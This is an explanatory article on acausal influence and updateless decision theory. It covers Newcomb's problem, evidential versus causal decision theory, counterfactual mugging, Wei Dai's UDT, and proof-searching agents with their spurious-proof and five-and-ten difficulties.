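# Acausal influence and updateless decision theory: can a decision affect a prediction of it?

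## Predictors, decisions and what affecting a prediction could mean

Acausal influence is a disputed relation in which a decision makes a difference to something it does not cause, usually a prediction of that decision made beforehand. It is a topic in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose given its beliefs and aims. It arises in problems that contain a predictor, meaning anything that models an agent's decision and acts on that model. A lender who guesses whether an applicant will repay is a modest predictor. Decision theorists usually work with an idealised one that is honest and very nearly always right, and many of them call it Omega. Omega has already made its prediction and acted on it by the time the agent chooses, so it is unclear whether the choice can still affect the prediction, or what affecting it would mean.

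### Newcomb's problem

The debate began with a puzzle about two boxes. A clear box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box or both boxes. Before you faced this choice, a predictor with an excellent record examined you. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected you to take both. You know all of this, but not which prediction it made.

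| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| You take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The physicist William Newcomb thought up the puzzle. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard it from a mutual friend at a cocktail party, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), and published it in 1969.

The case for taking both boxes is that the million is either already in the opaque box or not. If it is, taking both gets you $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it isn't, taking both gets you $1,000 instead of nothing. Either way, you are $1,000 better off. This is called the dominance argument, because one option dominates another when it does better in every possible state of the world.

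The case for taking only the opaque box starts from the predictor's record. People who take both boxes nearly always find the opaque one empty, while people who take only the opaque one nearly always get a million. If you have no reason to think yourself an exception, you should expect about a million from taking one box and about a thousand from taking both.

Neither argument has won general agreement. Martin Gardner put the puzzle to readers of *Scientific American*, and his *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974) reports that of the first 148 letters that tried to resolve it, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured both. The remaining writers proposed ways of cheating or thought the set-up impossible. Philosophers lean the other way. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020, 39 per cent of the 1,071 who answered accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 31 per cent accepted or leaned towards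 one, and 31 per cent gave some other answer.

### Two rules for choosing

The two arguments rest on two general rules. Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by the outcomes an agent should expect given that it does them, while causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by what they would cause. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) states both rules compactly. Let A be the act and U the utility, a number for how good the outcome is to the agent. A follower of EDT picks the act a with the highest E(U | A = a), the expected utility conditional on a. A follower of CDT picks the act with the highest E(U(a)), where U(a) is the utility that would result if an outside intervention set the act to a. To calculate U(a), one replaces whatever normally determines the act with a, then recalculates only what is causally downstream of the act.

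Take utility to be dollars, and let R be the probability that the prediction is correct, the same for people who take one box and people who take two. Under EDT the two options are worth:

- one box: R × $1,000,000
- both boxes: R × $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,001,000

Taking one box has the higher expected value when R, the predictor's accuracy, is greater than 0.5005, so a predictor barely better than a coin toss is enough. At R = 0.9, taking one box is worth $900,000 and taking both is worth $101,000. CDT instead uses p, the probability that the opaque box is full, which the choice does not change. Taking one box is then worth p × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000 more, so a follower of CDT takes both boxes at any R.

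The rules therefore start to disagree at a much lower predictor accuracy than most people's intuitions do. Nozick presumed in 1969 that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60 per cent of the time. Neal (2026) quotes this remark in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* but thinks many people would still take one box.

As Neal points out, the EDT calculation requires R to hold for you in particular, given everything you know about yourself. Neal discusses a story in which the predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She knows that such students nearly always take both boxes, so she can infer before choosing that her opaque box is empty. Her choice then gives her no further evidence about the box, so EDT and CDT no longer disagree.

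In the letter that Gardner printed, Nozick objects to the evidential reasoning with the case of a man who does not know which of two men is his father. One of the two carried a gene that causes a fatal disease and also a tendency towards scholarship. The man would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but by the evidential reasoning he should choose baseball, because an academic career would be a sign of the gene. Nozick called such reasoning "perfectly wild", since the man's choice is evidence about who his father is but does not affect it. But Nozick also warned against settling a hard case merely by pointing to an easy one that resembles it. A prediction, unlike a gene, may be a model of the person's deliberation, and this difference matters later.

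People who favour taking one box object that followers of CDT end up poorer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the usual reply, which is that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. A causal theorist can agree that it would be wise to cultivate a disposition to take one box before the predictor makes its prediction, and still hold that the act of taking one box gives up $1,000.

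### The twin Prisoner's Dilemma

The predictor can be an ordinary person. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis, 1979), two people in separate rooms can each take or leave $1,000, and each receives $1,000,000 if and only if the other leaves the thousand. Taking it is the dominant choice for each, yet both do better if both leave it. If the two reason alike, each one's choice serves as a prediction of the other's, and Lewis concluded that the dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side. It doesn't matter who chooses first, because the puzzle requires only that the prediction be causally independent of the choice, and predicting early is just one way to ensure that. Lewis thought the best way to predict someone's choice was simulation, which means building a replica of the person, putting it in a replica of the predicament and watching what it does. A like-minded stranger is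 a rough replica, and the same threshold of 0.5005 applies. Lewis would still take the thousand however alike the two were, because taking it has no effect on whether the million arrives. One objection is that exact twins always choose alike, so the only possible outcomes are a thousand each or a million each.

### Judging a choice before and after an observation

In the standard problem, you learn nothing about the prediction until you have chosen. In other problems you learn something about it first, and describing those problems requires a few more terms. An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it assigns before it makes the observations in question. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible observation.

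Suppose the second box is clear as well, so that you see whether the million is there. Two observations and two actions make four policies:

| Policy | Result |
|---|---|
| Take one box whatever you see | $1,000,000 if the predictor is right |
| Take both whatever you see | $1,000 if the predictor is right |
| One box if the million is there, both if not | Either prediction comes true: $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
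| Both if the million is there, one box if not | Neither prediction comes true: $1,001,000 or $0 |

With an accurate predictor, committing before you look to take one box whatever you see is worth about $1 million, and committing to take both whatever you see is worth about $1,000. Once you have looked and seen the million, taking both gets you an extra $1,000 for certain. Neal reports that advocates of EDT and of CDT widely agree on taking both at that point. So the better policy, judged from the prior, can include an act that is worse given what you now know.

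A policy is ex ante optimal if it is best as judged before the relevant observations. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, describe the ex ante perspective as asking what the agent would have wanted to commit to at some earlier, possibly hypothetical, time. For the ordinary opaque box and a predictor who is right 75 per cent of the time, they value a commitment to one box at $750,000 and a commitment to both at $251,000, the same values that EDT gives. A follower of CDT would prefer committing to one box only if the commitment came early enough to cause the prediction. If the predictor based the prediction on the agent's DNA at birth, a follower of CDT would still commit to taking both boxes at any later date.

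In updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility under its prior and follows that policy whatever it later observes. The best-known test of UDT is counterfactual mugging, in which Omega asks you for money after you have lost a coin toss.

### Four senses of "affect"

Almost nobody defends the idea that a choice can affect an earlier prediction by changing the past, so that Omega predicted two boxes yesterday but, because of what you do today, turns out to have predicted one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Backward Causation* (2001) explains that even philosophers who think a cause can come after its effect mostly reject this. They distinguish making the past different from what it was, which is incoherent, from influencing the past so that it became what it was. Similarly, ordinary causes help to make the future what it will be,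 but they do not change it. The point that "the money is already there or it isn't" therefore rules out, on its own, only changing the prediction. The dominance argument also needs the contents of the box to be independent of the choice in whatever sense matters for deciding, and the dispute is about whether they are.

In the standard Newcomb problem, the act does not cause the prediction, and Nozick expressly set aside influence backwards in time. But something about the agent does cause the prediction. Sjölander draws the problem as a causal diagram with an arrow to the prediction from the agent's decision theory, but none from the act. One can then ask how a population would fare if a policy-maker had everyone follow EDT or everyone follow CDT. Suppose the predictor is accurate enough for EDT's followers to take one box. CDT's followers do better only if switching from EDT to CDT raises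 the probability that the predictor expects two boxes by less than the ratio of the small prize to the large one, here 0.001. A causal theorist can accept this result and still take both boxes, because it compares the effects of following each theory and leaves open what to do once the prediction has been made.

A choice can also be evidence about the prediction. If you find that you are about to leave the clear box, you should become more confident that the million is in the other one, much as the man in Nozick's example should revise his opinion of his parentage. Causal theorists don't count this as a reason to leave the clear box. Stalnaker (1980) proposed a causal formula for expected utility in *Letter to David Lewis*, written in 1972, and wrote there of the person who takes both boxes that "you could have changed only the fair betting odds, not the facts".

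Finally, the choice might fix the output of a computation that the predictor also runs. Suppose Omega runs your decision procedure on a description of the two boxes, and later you run the same procedure yourself. The two results agree for the same reason that two working calculators agree on 7 × 8, and no signal passes between them. If choosing consists in settling what the procedure outputs, then you also settle what Omega found. Leslie (1991) called this kind of relation "quasi-causing", in which an agent ensures what a double does without causing it, and held that it is as good as causing for getting things done.

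An old objection to backward causation has more force against the claim that an agent fixes a program's output. Newcomb imagined that the predictor writes down an integer and that you get the million only if the integer is prime. The objection is that your choice can't make a number prime. Nozick answered, in Gardner's column, that a believer in backward causation need only claim that your choice affects which number the predictor wrote. But a given program's output on a given input is itself a mathematical fact, as settled as the fact that 7 is prime. Those who say the agent fixes that output have to explain in what sense anyone can fix such a fact.

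These distinctions leave three answers worth testing. The first is that the choice is only evidence about the prediction. Defenders of EDT and CDT can both accept this, but they disagree about whether evidence is enough to act on. The second is that the choice can cause the prediction in the ordinary forward direction, because the agent choosing may be the simulation that the predictor is running. The third is that the choice determines the prediction through a shared computation. This is the idea behind functional decision theory (FDT), which ranks the possible outputs of the agent's decision function, counting everything that depends on them. The last two answers are easy to confuse because in both the prediction depends on the agent's choice. Cooper and colleagues distinguish them by what a single agent controls. An agent who may be a simulation influences the prediction if it is one and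 the real choice of boxes if it is not, whereas an agent who determines the output of a shared computation influences both at once.

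## Updateless decision theory and counterfactual mugging

In Newcomb's problem, the prediction determines how much money is in a box in front of you, whereas in counterfactual mugging it determines only what you would have received if a coin had landed the other way. Vladimir Nesov posed the problem in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a post on LessWrong, the forum where most early discussion of updateless decision theory took place.

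Omega tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, and asks you for $100. It would have paid you $10,000 on heads if it had predicted that you would pay on tails. You know that Omega is honest and can work out what you would do if asked, even when it never asks.

Before the toss, the policy of paying has an expected gain of

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

and the policy of refusing has an expected gain of zero, because no money changes hands on either side of the coin. After the toss, paying leaves you $100 poorer and you will never see the $10,000.

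Nesov's stipulations remove most of the ordinary reasons for paying. Paying changes nothing else in reality. You will never meet Omega again, so paying can't build your reputation. You hear of the game only after the coin has landed, so you couldn't have signed a contract beforehand that made refusing more expensive than paying, such as one to forfeit $1,000 to a third party if you refused to pay the $100. Nesov also stipulates that the coin is deterministic. Even if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is true, and different outcomes of some events all occur in different branches, this coin lands tails in nearly every branch. You therefore can't justify paying as a gift to a large number of real people like you who saw heads.

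Followers of EDT and CDT both keep the $100, at least if they are sure that they are not Omega's simulation. But before the toss, a follower of EDT would have committed to paying, and so would a follower of CDT if the commitment came before Omega modelled them. Both rules are therefore dynamically inconsistent on this problem, meaning that their followers would commit in advance to an act that they reject when the time comes.

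### Earlier and simpler versions

Nesov's problem had a close precursor. In a 2007 blog post, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran described an example from his conversations with Joshua Von Korff, a physics graduate student at Berkeley. A traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god each day. The traveller may give the beggar a penny. The god gives a gold coin to a traveller who would have given a penny to a beggar, and nothing to anyone else. The beggar corresponds to tails in Nesov's problem and the god to heads. One difference is that these meetings recur. Von Korff pointed out that if people could get food only in this way, everyone would see the generous doing well and generosity would spread. It could not spread this way in Nesov's problem, where the offer is made only once.

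Von Korff also had a general rule of planning all your future decisions to maximise expected utility as you judge it now, and then sticking to the plan. *Timeline of decision theory*, first compiled by Issa Rice, dates Easwaran's post to 30 May 2007 and notes that the post doesn't make clear when Von Korff had these ideas or whether he wrote them up. The idea is therefore at least 21 months older than Nesov's post of 19 March 2009, but the evidence for this is Easwaran's account.

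*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a card game that is equivalent to counterfactual mugging but needs no superhuman predictor such as Omega. Alice receives a card that is equally likely to be High or Low, and she may show it to another player, who is good at working out how she thinks. She wants that player to believe the card is low. Showing a low card would prove that it is low, but if she is someone who shows low cards, the other player can tell that any card she hides is high.

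Suppose that Alice loses p² dollars, where p is the probability that the other player assigns to High. If she shows every low card, she loses nothing when her card is low and $1 when it is high, an average of 50 cents. If she never shows a card, p stays at one half and she loses 25 cents every time. Never showing is the better policy, but when her card is low, it requires her to lose 25 cents she could have saved by showing it. The policy benefits her only when her card is high.

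### Dai's proposal

Paying Omega requires a decision rule that gives some weight to heads even after you have seen tails. Wei Dai proposed one in August 2009 in the post *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which did not yet use the name "updateless". Dai assembled the theory from ideas under discussion on LessWrong, while Eliezer Yudkowsky's related "timeless" decision theory was still unpublished.

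Dai asks you to imagine that you are an AI's decision algorithm. You have access to your own source code, S, and to an input string, X, containing all your memories and sensory data. You must return an output, Y. Answering "run S" doesn't explain how you should choose Y, because the question is what S should be.

Suppose that S returns Y on input X. Any program that calls S with input X will then receive Y, which may change what the program does next. Dai calls these effects the computational consequences of the choice. A wider class, the logical consequences, includes effects on programs that never call S. Such a program might call S′, a different piece of code that always gives the same output as S, returns only the first bit of S's output, or agrees with S on only some inputs. Two computations are logically dependent when the output of one follows, wholly or partly, from the output of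 the other. When you choose what S returns, you also at least partly determine the output of every computation that logically depends on S.

Dai treats the universe as a program that runs S, or more generally as a mathematical object that contains S. You may not know which program your universe is, so you need preferences about all the candidates, P1, P2, P3 and so on. Each program has an execution history, a full record of what happens when it runs. Your utility function assigns a number to each list of histories, with one history for each program. If you care about what happens in each program independently of the others, the utility function reduces to a weight for each program and a utility for each history.

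When the agent receives X, it does the following:

1. For each possible output Y, it estimates how probable each list of histories would be if S returned Y on input X.
2. It multiplies the probability of each list by the utility of that list, and adds up the results.
3. It returns the output with the highest total.

An agent usually cannot calculate everything that follows from its own output, so Dai assigns the first step to a "mathematical intuition" subroutine and does not specify how it works. Dai lists two unsolved problems: how to handle uncertainty about mathematics, and how to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs. The use of expected utility for mathematical uncertainty is also a placeholder.

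In these steps, Dai's agent uses X to find the places where a program calls S with that input, but it doesn't change the programs' weights. An ordinary Bayesian who observes X sets the probability of every world that conflicts with X to zero and scales up the rest. Dai's agent can ignore a program that never calls S with input X and doesn't depend on the output in any other way, because that program will run identically whatever the agent does. But a program that does depend on the output keeps its full weight, even if it describes a world in which the agent observes something else.

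### The mugging as a program

Dai wrote counterfactual mugging as a short program that takes the result of the coin toss as its argument. Dai had Omega ask for money on heads. With the labels swapped to match Nesov's, the program works like this:

- On tails, the agent starts with $100. If S returns "pay" on the input "tails", the program subtracts $100.
- On heads, the agent starts with $100. If Omega's prediction of S on the input "tails" is "pay", the program adds $10,000.

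With a perfect predictor, the final balances are:

| Output of S on "tails" | Balance after tails | Balance after heads | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

Paying has a higher average payoff than refusing, by Nesov's $4,950. On heads, the program never calls S with the input "tails", but it contains Omega's prediction of what S would return on that input. An agent that has seen tails therefore cannot ignore what happens on heads. This assumes that the agent's mathematical intuition links the prediction to S's output. If the agent thought the two were unrelated, it would expect paying only to lose it $100 on tails, so it would refuse.

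The link doesn't have to be perfect. Let R be the probability that Omega's prediction is right, the same for agents that pay and agents that refuse. The average balances are then:

- pay: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × ($100 + R × $10,000) = $50 + R × $5,000
- refuse: 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × ($100 + (1 − R) × $10,000) = $5,100 − R × $5,000

Paying is better when R × $10,000 is more than $5,050, or R > 0.505. At R = 0.6, paying is worth $3,050 and refusing is worth $2,100.

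A policy of paying is worthwhile only if it raises the probability of the prize on heads by more than 0.01, the ratio of $100 to $10,000. The threshold of 0.5005 in Newcomb's problem comes from the same rule, with a ratio of 0.001. A predictor can be accurate overall and still fail this condition. If nine people in ten refuse, a predictor that always forecasts refusal is right 90 per cent of the time, but nobody can win the prize by paying.

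### How an updateless agent learns

Dai used an urn example to answer the objection that an agent that never updates can't learn anything. The urn holds five red balls and five white ones, which are drawn one at a time without replacement. Before each draw, the agent sees the colours so far and states a probability that the next ball will be red. Its score for the draw is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour drawn. The agent wants the best average score over all 10! (3,628,800) orders in which the balls could appear.

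Consider what it should answer after seeing two red balls. Of all the orders, 806,400 begin with two reds, and the agent's answer to "red, red" affects its score only in those. The third ball is red in 302,400 of them and white in the other 504,000. If the answer is q, the part of the total score that depends on it is

302,400 × log q + 504,000 × log(1 − q)

and this is highest at q = 3/8. A Bayesian would give the same answer, because three of the eight remaining balls are red. Dai's agent gets there without ruling out the orders that begin differently. They stay in the sum, but they contribute the same amount whatever q is, so they make no difference to the choice.

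In Dai's sample run, the agent answered 0.5, then 0.44, 0.375 and 0.43, always matching the share of red balls left in the urn. Its total score was −7.98. An agent that ignored the draws and answered 0.5 every time would have scored −10.

In the urn case, the agent's answer to "red, red" matters only in runs where it sees two reds, but in the mugging, its answer to "tails" also matters on heads, because Omega predicts it. Choosing from the prior can lead to a different act than choosing after an update only when what the agent would do after one observation makes a difference in a world where it observes something else.

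### From single outputs to whole policies

Dai's first version of the theory picks the best output for the input the agent has received, and relies on logical dependence to coordinate that output with the agent's other instances. An instance is any physical or simulated process that carries out the agent's decision computation. Dai found a case in which this coordination fails. Omega has copied you and numbered the copies 1 and 2. Each copy sees its own number and chooses option A or option B without communicating with the other. Each copy gets $10 if their choices differ and nothing if they match.

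Suppose you are copy 1. If your choosing A implies that copy 2 also chooses A, then by symmetry your choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses B, and you get nothing either way. If your choosing A instead implies that copy 2 chooses B, then both of your options lead to $10, so you are indifferent and might as well choose A. But copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A, so you both get nothing.

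Dai corrected this by choosing the whole policy before using the input, a change that *Timeline of decision theory* dates to 18 February 2010. This example has four policies: both copies choose A, both choose B, copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B, or the reverse. The last two are equally good. Because the copies run the same code, they break the tie in the same way. Each then looks up the action for its own number, so they choose different options and each gets $10.

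The same thing can happen when an agent sees how a coin has landed and chooses between $10 and $20, but gets nothing if it would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. An agent following the original theory can settle on $10, because if it expects that it would have chosen $10 had the coin landed the other way, it does best by choosing $10 now. With the corrected theory, the agent always chooses $20.

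Dai called the corrected version UDT1.1 and the original UDT1. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, set out both formally. For UDT1.1, let f be a policy and let E be a list of execution histories, one for each program that the agent cares about. The expected utility of f is

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

where the sum runs over all possible lists E. M(f, E) is the probability, according to the agent's mathematical intuition, that the programs would produce the histories in E if the agent followed f, and U(E) is the utility of that list. The agent finds the policy f* with the highest total, and on receiving X it returns f*(X). The input plays no part in finding f*, so an agent that remembers f* never has to repeat the calculation. In UDT1, M depends on one input and one output instead of a whole policy.

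In the mugging, the agent makes no choice on heads, so only f("tails") matters. Each list E contains one history for tails and one for heads, and U(E) is the average of the two final balances. If f("tails") is to pay, M assigns probability R to balances of $0 and $10,100, with utility 5,050, and probability 1 − R to balances of $0 and $100, with utility 50. The expected utility is 50 + 5,000R, as before.

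The coin's probability of one half enters this calculation through U, not M. It measures how much the agent cares about each side of the toss, and seeing tails does not change what the agent cares about. If Omega returns a week later with the same offer, based on the same toss, the agent still gives heads a weight of one half, so it pays again. It will keep paying each week, however many times it has already lost $100 on a toss that it knows came up tails.

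*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) gives the general argument for choosing policies. An agent that chooses a policy can always pick the one an updating agent would follow, but an updating agent can't always follow the best policy. The paper illustrates this with a blackmailer who has released a computer virus and demands payment. The best policy is to refuse, even after seeing that the virus is out, because a blackmailer who can predict a refusal has less reason to release it. This argument measures success from the prior, so it doesn't settle whether an agent that already knows it has lost the coin toss should still care how things looked beforehand.

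### No-mega and the choice of prior

The calculations so far use a prior in which Omega is the only predictor. *The counterfactual anti-mugging*, Caspian's comment on Nesov's post, adds a second predictor called No-mega. No-mega is as trustworthy as Omega, but it asks for nothing and pays $10,000 only to people who would have refused Omega's request.

Suppose you are about to open a box. No-mega will come out with probability p, and Omega will come out and toss its coin with probability 1 − p. With accurate predictions, the two policies have expected gains of:

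- pay Omega on tails: (1 − p) × $4,950
- refuse Omega on tails: p × $10,000

Paying is better only if p is less than 4,950/14,950, or about 0.33. If the two predictors are equally likely, refusing is worth $5,000 and paying is worth $2,475. A reply to Caspian gives the threshold as 9/29, about 0.31, because it uses payoffs of 10 and −1, as if Omega had asked for $1,000.

The case for paying needs a prior that includes Omega's presence but not the result of the coin toss. Once Omega is standing in front of you, you know that No-mega isn't there, but you also know that the coin came up tails. If you drop No-mega from the calculation because of what you have learned, then by the same reasoning you should drop heads, and paying just loses you $100. In Nesov's story you learn about the game and the result together, so you never know the first without the second. UDT does not settle which facts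 go into the prior, so someone has to decide.

Some defenders of paying answer that critics must accept a thought experiment's set-up as given. If critics may add any predictor, they can overturn the verdict in any problem. For example, a being that rewards people who would take both boxes could make one-boxing the worse policy in Newcomb's problem. This is a fair reason to leave No-mega out when comparing decision theories, but it doesn't help an agent that really meets Omega and has to decide what its prior was.

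Whether such an agent should pay depends on how likely the two predictors are. One answer in *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?* is that an agent with a broad prior pays because muggers are more likely to exist than anti-muggers. The answer mentions the universal prior, which favours worlds with short descriptions and roughly halves a world's weight for each extra bit of description. A description of No-mega has to include Omega's game as well as No-mega's response to it, so No-mega should get less weight. Paying is better if No-mega is less than 0.495 times as likely as Omega, so two extra bits would be enough. But a broad prior contains a great many possible predictors, some rewarding payment and some punishing it, and the agent's choice depends on their combined effect, which can't be worked out by comparing the lengths of two descriptions.

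A participant in the discussion of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* suggested that an updateless agent with a broad prior would end up obeying "random imperatives from imaginary Gods". Another replied that ordinary Bayesians have the same problem. Someone who starts out confident that a god will reward them after death for never eating apples will never eat one. The comparison works for that god because nothing the believer sees before death counts against it. But for other gods, there would be evidence if they didn't exist. An ordinary Bayesian stops obeying such a god as the evidence builds up, while an updateless agent may go on obeying it for the sake of worlds in which the god exists and predicts what the agent does in this one.

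UDT therefore depends more on its prior than an updating theory does, because later observations can't correct the weights. *Embedded Agency* calls UDT an elegant solution to a fairly broad class of problems, but one that makes sense only if the agent's earlier self can foresee every situation. An agent that had never considered anything like Omega would have no policy for meeting it, and would have to construct a prior after the fact.

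## How an agent program can determine its predictor's output

Dai left open how an updateless agent could discover that Omega's prediction depends on its own output. In 2010 Nesov and another LessWrong contributor, Vladimir Slepnev, showed that in simple cases an agent can discover this by proving theorems about its own source code.

### A program with nothing to set

Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, wrote Newcomb's problem as a short program. The function agent() returns 1 to take only the opaque box and 2 to take both, and world() returns the agent's winnings. With the names changed slightly, it looks like this:

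```
world():
    opaque = 0 if agent() == 2, otherwise 1000000
    extra  = 1000 if agent() == 2, otherwise 0
    return opaque + extra
```

The line for the opaque box contains Omega's prediction, and the line for the extra $1,000 contains the actual choice. Nothing in the program is random, and agent() can read the source code of both functions.

Controlling something usually means setting a variable that it depends on, as when you turn the dial on a heater. But world() takes no input, so its code alone determines what it returns. That code calls agent(), but *Controlling Constant Programs* (Nesov, 2010) points out that you could replace each call with the full code of agent(), leaving no obvious variable to set. What agent() returns is a mathematical fact too, so it is hard to see what the agent has left to decide.

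Nesov's answer depends on what the agent can deduce. The output of world() is already determined, but agent() may not be able to work it out. The agent knows some facts about the two programs and can prove others, but it normally can't prove what it will itself return. It settles that question by deciding, since "agent() = 1" is true if its deliberation ends in 1 and false otherwise. So if the agent has already proved that "agent() = 1" implies something about world(), returning 1 settles that too.

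### Acting on a proof

Slepnev's agent does the following:

1. It searches all proofs up to some maximum length for theorems of the form "agent() = A implies world() = U".
2. It picks out the theorem with the largest U.
3. It returns the A in that theorem.

In the Newcomb program, the proofs are short. Suppose that agent() = 1. Then the opaque box holds $1,000,000 and the extra is zero, so world() returns 1,000,000. Suppose instead that agent() = 2. Then the opaque box is empty and the extra is $1,000, so world() returns 1,000. Neither proof needs to look inside agent(). The agent now has two theorems:

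- agent() = 1 implies world() = 1,000,000
- agent() = 2 implies world() = 1,000

It returns 1, which makes the premise of the million-dollar theorem true, and world() duly returns 1,000,000.

The theorem about taking both boxes is now true because agent() does not return 2. In standard logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false, whatever Q is. So agent() = 2 implies winnings of $1,000, but it also implies winnings of a trillion dollars. If the agent proved the trillion-dollar version, it would take both boxes.

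Slepnev argues by contradiction that this won't happen. Suppose the agent proved a second figure for taking both boxes, say $2,000. The two figures contradict each other, so a few more steps would prove that agent() does not return 2. From there the agent could prove that taking both boxes yields a trillion dollars, and it would return 2. But a formal system that can handle basic arithmetic can prove the result of any program that finishes running, so it could also prove that agent() does return 2, which would make the system inconsistent. If the system is consistent and the search is long enough to include those extra steps, the agent finds exactly one figure for each action.

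The agent can't prove its own decision in advance, for much the same reason. If it proved early in its search that agent() = 1, it could prove that agent() is not 2. From that it could prove that if agent() = 2, it gets a trillion dollars, since any conditional with a false premise is true, and it would then take both boxes. The agent can't go through this whole argument itself to deduce that it will take one box, because the argument assumes that the agent's formal system is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. An outsider who trusts the system can still use the argument to predict the agent.

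Slepnev presented this as a workable meaning for "could" in a deterministic world. The agent knows its own code perfectly but still compares the consequences of each action, because it never discovers that one of them is impossible. For an agent that takes one box, "world() = 1,000" is a false statement about what a program computes, so no possible world matches it. Nesov concluded that a decision problem doesn't need to specify these alternative worlds or how much the agent values them. The agent cares about what the one actual program returns, and the alternatives appear only as steps in its proofs.

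### A predictor with different code

In Slepnev's program, Omega predicts the agent by calling agent() itself. A much simpler method would work here: write 1 in place of both calls and run the program, do the same with 2, and pick the better result. Slepnev agreed in the comments that proof search adds little in such cases. Nesov's variant shows where it matters:

```
world2():
    opaque = 0 if agent2() == 2, otherwise 1000000
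    extra  = 1000 if agent() == 2, otherwise 0
    return opaque + extra
```

Here agent2() is Omega's model of the agent. It always gives the same output as agent(), but the two programs may have nothing else in common.

If the agent treats only the visible call to agent() as under its control, it reasons like a follower of CDT and returns 2 for the extra $1,000. But agent2() also returns 2, so the opaque box is empty and the agent gets only the $1,000. *Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs* (2012) writes CDT as a program that assigns one variable to its own call and a separate variable to any other function that takes too long to evaluate. If the prediction calls the same function, both calls share one variable and even this version of CDT takes one box. It wrongly takes both boxes when Omega's model is a different piece of code.

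A proof-searching agent first proves that agent2() = agent(). It can then substitute one for the other, which turns world2() back into Slepnev's program, and the same two theorems follow. The agent takes one box and gets the million. Proving the equation is the only extra step. If that proof is too long for the search, the agent can't derive a definite amount for either action, so it can't compare the two.

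Nesov's third version, world3(action), makes this mistake easier to make. It takes the agent's choice as an explicit input but still calls agent2() for the prediction, so a programmer would naturally assume that the agent controls only the input. Nesov recommends replacing the input with agent(), which gives world2() again, and then working out from scratch what depends on the agent's decision. A problem statement can correctly describe how the action enters and still omit another place where the same decision matters.

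Nesov called this kind of control "ambient control" because the agent may exert it from anywhere in the world program. The agent starts out "nowhere and everywhere", in Nesov's phrase, and part of its task is to find out which facts depend on its decision.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* turns the idea into a general procedure for choosing policies. The procedure considers the possible outcomes from best to worst, checks each available policy against each outcome, and returns the first policy that provably (in arithmetic) leads to the outcome being considered. The paper applies it to a version of its virus blackmail example in which the blackmailer has the agent's original source code and strikes only if confident of payment. The agent loses nothing if the blackmailer holds back, $100 million if the agent pays, and $150 million if the blackmailer strikes and the agent refuses. The procedure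 starts with the outcome of losing nothing. It finds no proof that paying leads there, but it finds a proof that refusing does, because the copy of the code that the blackmailer examines would refuse too. It therefore returns "refuse".

No separate step has to locate that copy, since any proof about the outcome must take account of it. This takes much less work than methods that need someone to label every copy of the agent beforehand. However, checking whether a proof exists requires a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop. The paper therefore offers the procedure as a definition of the best policy, not as something to run. The procedure also depends on proofs, so it doesn't help when a predictor has an excellent record but unknown workings, which gives the agent good evidence of a match but no way to prove it. *Embedded Agency* mentions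 the idea that an agent should have less control over imperfect models the less they resemble it, but leaves open how that would work.

### The five-and-ten problem

Slepnev's agent avoids absurd theorems in the Newcomb program because the sensible theorems are easy to prove and the agent finishes its search before acting. An agent that stops at the first suitable proof could act on an absurd theorem.

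In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note and cares only about money. *Embedded Agency* describes a version in which the agent looks for a proof that taking the $5 yields more than taking the $10. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. If the agent searches for long enough, it always finds such a proof and takes the $5, even though one would expect no such proof to exist.

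Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0". The argument goes like this:

1. Suppose P has a proof.
2. The agent will eventually find a proof of this kind and take the $5.
3. The part of P about the $5 is then true because the agent gets $5. The part about the $10 is true because its premise is false.
4. So P is true.

These steps prove that if P is provable, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, proved in 1955, a system that can prove this about a sentence can also prove the sentence itself. So P is provable, and the agent takes the $5.

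*Embedded Agency* calls this a spurious proof. The agent turns down the $10 because it has proved that taking the $10 would yield nothing, but that statement is true only because the agent turns it down. Further thought won't correct the mistake, since the agent has proved nothing false.

This agent takes the $10 only by default, but changing that may not fix the problem. Suppose an agent instead looks for any proof of what the two actions yield, shortest first, and takes the better one. It would take the $10 here, because working out the payoffs from the world program takes only a very short proof. If the world program runs through a long calculation before paying out, that proof has to follow the calculation and gets longer. The spurious proof can skip the calculation, so the agent may find the spurious proof first.

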